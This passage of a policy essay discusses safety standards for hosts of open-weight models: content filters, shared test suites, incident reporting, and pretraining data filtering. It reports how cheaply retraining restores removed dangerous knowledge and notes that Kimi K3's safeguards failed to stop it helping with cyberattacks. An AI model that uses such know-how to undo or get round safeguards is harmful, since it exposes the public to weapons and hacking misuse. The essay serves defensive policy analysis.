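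Applying a policy the host has written is much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest stated similar rules using invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. A filter succeeded only if it identified exactly which rules the conversation had broken.

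| Filter | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

These scores understate how well the filters block requests. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a filter that found only five failed the test, although finding one may be enough to block a request. AI models wrote the conversations and policies, though human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked.

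Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% should concern hosts with unusual needs, because their policies depend on exceptions. A clinic might allow a description of an overdose in a patient's record but block a request for a lethal dose. Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, restores most of the lost accuracy. But these policies have about 29 rules, so each conversation would need about 29 checks.

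*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of posts from the social network Bluesky, found that more detailed instructions brought models' decisions closer to those of human moderators. Hosts may therefore do best with detailed rules that rarely depend on one another.

OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of computing power, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform it on complex risks. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast filters to choose which content a slower model examines. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of the company's recent launches.

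A small host can do much of this cheaply. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, Qwen3Guard can check a thousand requests and their answers for about 22 cents, so 10,000 exchanges a day would cost roughly $2, counting only the time the processor spends working. A host that rented a separate processor at $4 an hour would pay $96 a day even if the filter was mostly idle, so it would do better to run the filter on the machine that already runs the model.

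Nobody has to adopt these tools, and a host that declines loses only the customers who want a filter.

### A short list of rules for everyone

Minimum standards are easiest to agree on where hosts' rules and national laws already overlap. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, because nearly every country bans it. In April 2024, the child protection charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published a set of commitments called Safety by Design. The ten original signatories included the hub Civitai and the open-model developers Meta, Mistral and Stability AI, but not Hugging Face.

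The signatories promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models can produce it, assess the models they host, and publish their progress. Beyond these commitments, each could set its own rules, much as rival app stores set theirs on top of Apple's basic check.

For a small text host, the cost is little more than the price of a filter. Image hosts face higher costs because they need a matching service and also a classifier to catch newly generated pictures, which fingerprint matching misses. IFTAS could not afford to keep even a matching service running.

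Checking whether hosts keep these promises is unusually difficult. In many countries, a tester who makes a model produce an abuse image commits a crime. Waibl and colleagues refused for ethical reasons to write their own test requests about harm to children, although they used some from other sources. Progress reports therefore depend heavily on the companies' own accounts. Thorn cannot fine a company that breaks its promise, so criminal law is the stronger deterrent, and it applies whether or not the company signed.

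Hosts can agree more easily on a narrow shared minimum standard, but it leaves out other serious harms. The commitments Civitai signed in 2024 concerned children, so it continued to host models of real adults for another year. Even on child abuse material, the people most likely to cause harm may never sign. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

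A ban on helping with biological and chemical weapons is an obvious candidate for the next shared rule. Most hosts would accept the principle, but they would have to agree on how to distinguish weapons work from ordinary virology.

### Tests and warnings that hosts can share

Writing thousands of test prompts is too much work for most small hosts, but they could all use the same ones. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train for them. AILuminate can test a complete service with its filters as well as a bare model, so two hosts running the same model could get different grades if their filters differ. *SafePyramid*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues, adapted its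 ten subjects from AILuminate's hazard categories.

The test need not cost much to run. Generating 500-token answers to all 12,000 prompts with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $60 at Moonshot's price, plus the cost of grading. A marketplace could require a minimum grade, and a host that refused the test would lose the marketplace's customers.

To earn AILuminate's top grade, a service must answer fewer than 0.1% of the prompts unsafely, which allows up to 11 unsafe answers out of 12,000. That limit may be good enough for hateful jokes or bad legal advice, but a single unsafe answer is enough to cause a few kinds of harm.

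Governments can also test a model once on behalf of all its hosts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

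The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but outperformed all earlier open-weight models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Any host that later ran the weights would inherit this weakness, so all of them could learn from the result what their own filters needed to catch. But neither institute could make Moonshot fix the problem before publishing the weights.

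After a release, hosts will discover problems that the testers missed. In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, published guidance that divided safety duties among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and companies that build applications. Casper and colleagues cite the guidance for recommending incident reports and monitoring for misuse. If a host reported that a new trick gets past a common filter, for example, the filter's maker could send an update to all the hosts that subscribe.

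Incident reports would give hosts something to exchange, which they currently lack. A group of hosts that shared reports could exclude a member that never contributed any, and that host would stop receiving warnings from the others. This is closer to defederation than anything hosts can do with the models themselves. However, the group would have to keep some reports confidential, since describing a working attack also helps attackers. If it admitted only well-known companies for that reason, small hosts would miss the warnings they need most.

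### Safeguards that come with the weights

These standards have little effect on a self-hoster who wants to misuse a model. A developer can make misuse harder by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge to help even if someone strips out its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, the researchers removed everything it flagged. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions related to biological threats but showed no loss of ability in unrelated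 subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the material left out of their original training. The safeguard held for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The retraining is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing this filter takes about ten hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, or $50, if the attacker already has suitable texts. The cost is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text, so a model 100 times as large might cost $5,000 to retrain if it needed the same amount of text. That would deter most hobbyists but few organised criminals. Only one person needs to pay, because they can upload the restored model for everyone else.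 Hubs could make the safeguard last longer by deleting restored copies.

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments used protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected other tasks. Retraining the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, restored the lost ability for $47 to $79.

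Studies disagree about whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. In the protein models, the retraining needed to undo the filter grew with model size as a share of the original training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this share shrank with size in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Even so, undoing its most thorough filter in the largest model took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

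Developers may be able to improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out and also regularly trained the model to become worse at predicting it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining to recover as one trained with filtering alone. The $50 attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost about $1,000 if the same factor applied, but nobody has shown that it does.

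Filtering training data costs a host nothing, and outsiders can test the public weights to check what information the model has learned. A host that objects can't simply switch the safeguard off. But filtering fails if someone supplies the missing information, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous material placed in the prompt. Combining filtering with other training made this less effective, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

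Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering, and works poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity. It would do little about phishing, since any model that can write a business letter can also write a fraudulent one. They consider it an open question whether filtering would work against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

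Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Even with this safeguard, hosts received a model much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Baptista (2026) also reports Moonshot's announcement of the reduction in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. There seems to be no public test of how much retraining would restore the missing skill.

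Removing dangerous knowledge from every copy of a model also takes it away from vaccine researchers and security teams. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative that concentrates this knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep a complete version for approved users. This would help an approved hospital, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

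### Who would gain, and who would stay out?

Standards can favour large hosts, which spread the cost of testing and paperwork over many customers. The companies that founded ROOST could also steer it towards tools that suit them. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues instead that closed safety systems concentrate risk and that open ones let anybody improve them. The licence for gpt-oss-safeguard partly supports this, because any host can keep using and changing the model even if OpenAI loses interest in it. The larger version also fits on one data-centre processor.

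Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosure can reduce competition and often fails to inform people. They reply that safety cards are for technical staff, who can use them better than ordinary consumers can, and that disclosure duties should increase with a model's capabilities. Basing duties on capabilities is better than exempting small hosts, as Google's bulk email rules exempt small senders, because a three-person company can run a very dangerous model.

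A common standard might also impose one country's values on hosts elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues found that the EU, the United States, China and Britain took different approaches to advanced AI. The United States and Britain did not join the 64 signatories that endorsed a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Local policies avoid part of this problem, although a filter's training may still affect how it applies a word such as "hateful". A short list of minimum rules avoids more of it. Filtering the training data avoids the least, because the developer decides for everyone. For example, Moonshot's decision about hacking applies to both criminals and hospital security teams, whatever country they are in.

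The most serious objection is that only careful hosts will adopt a standard. Email authentication spread among bulk senders once Google and Yahoo could refuse their mail, and a standard for model hosts would need similar backing from hubs, marketplaces or large customers. Even with that backing, the standard would still not reach people who run a model at home to misuse it.

Many permissive hosts are merely careless, however, and better default settings could make them safer. Programs such as Ollama could come with a small filter already switched on. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. It has 0.6 billion parameters and needs about 1.2 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so many home computers could run it beside another model. Users could turn the filter off, whether to write fiction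 or to commit fraud. But if the owner of an exposed machine never changed the setting, the filter would still screen requests from strangers who found the machine.
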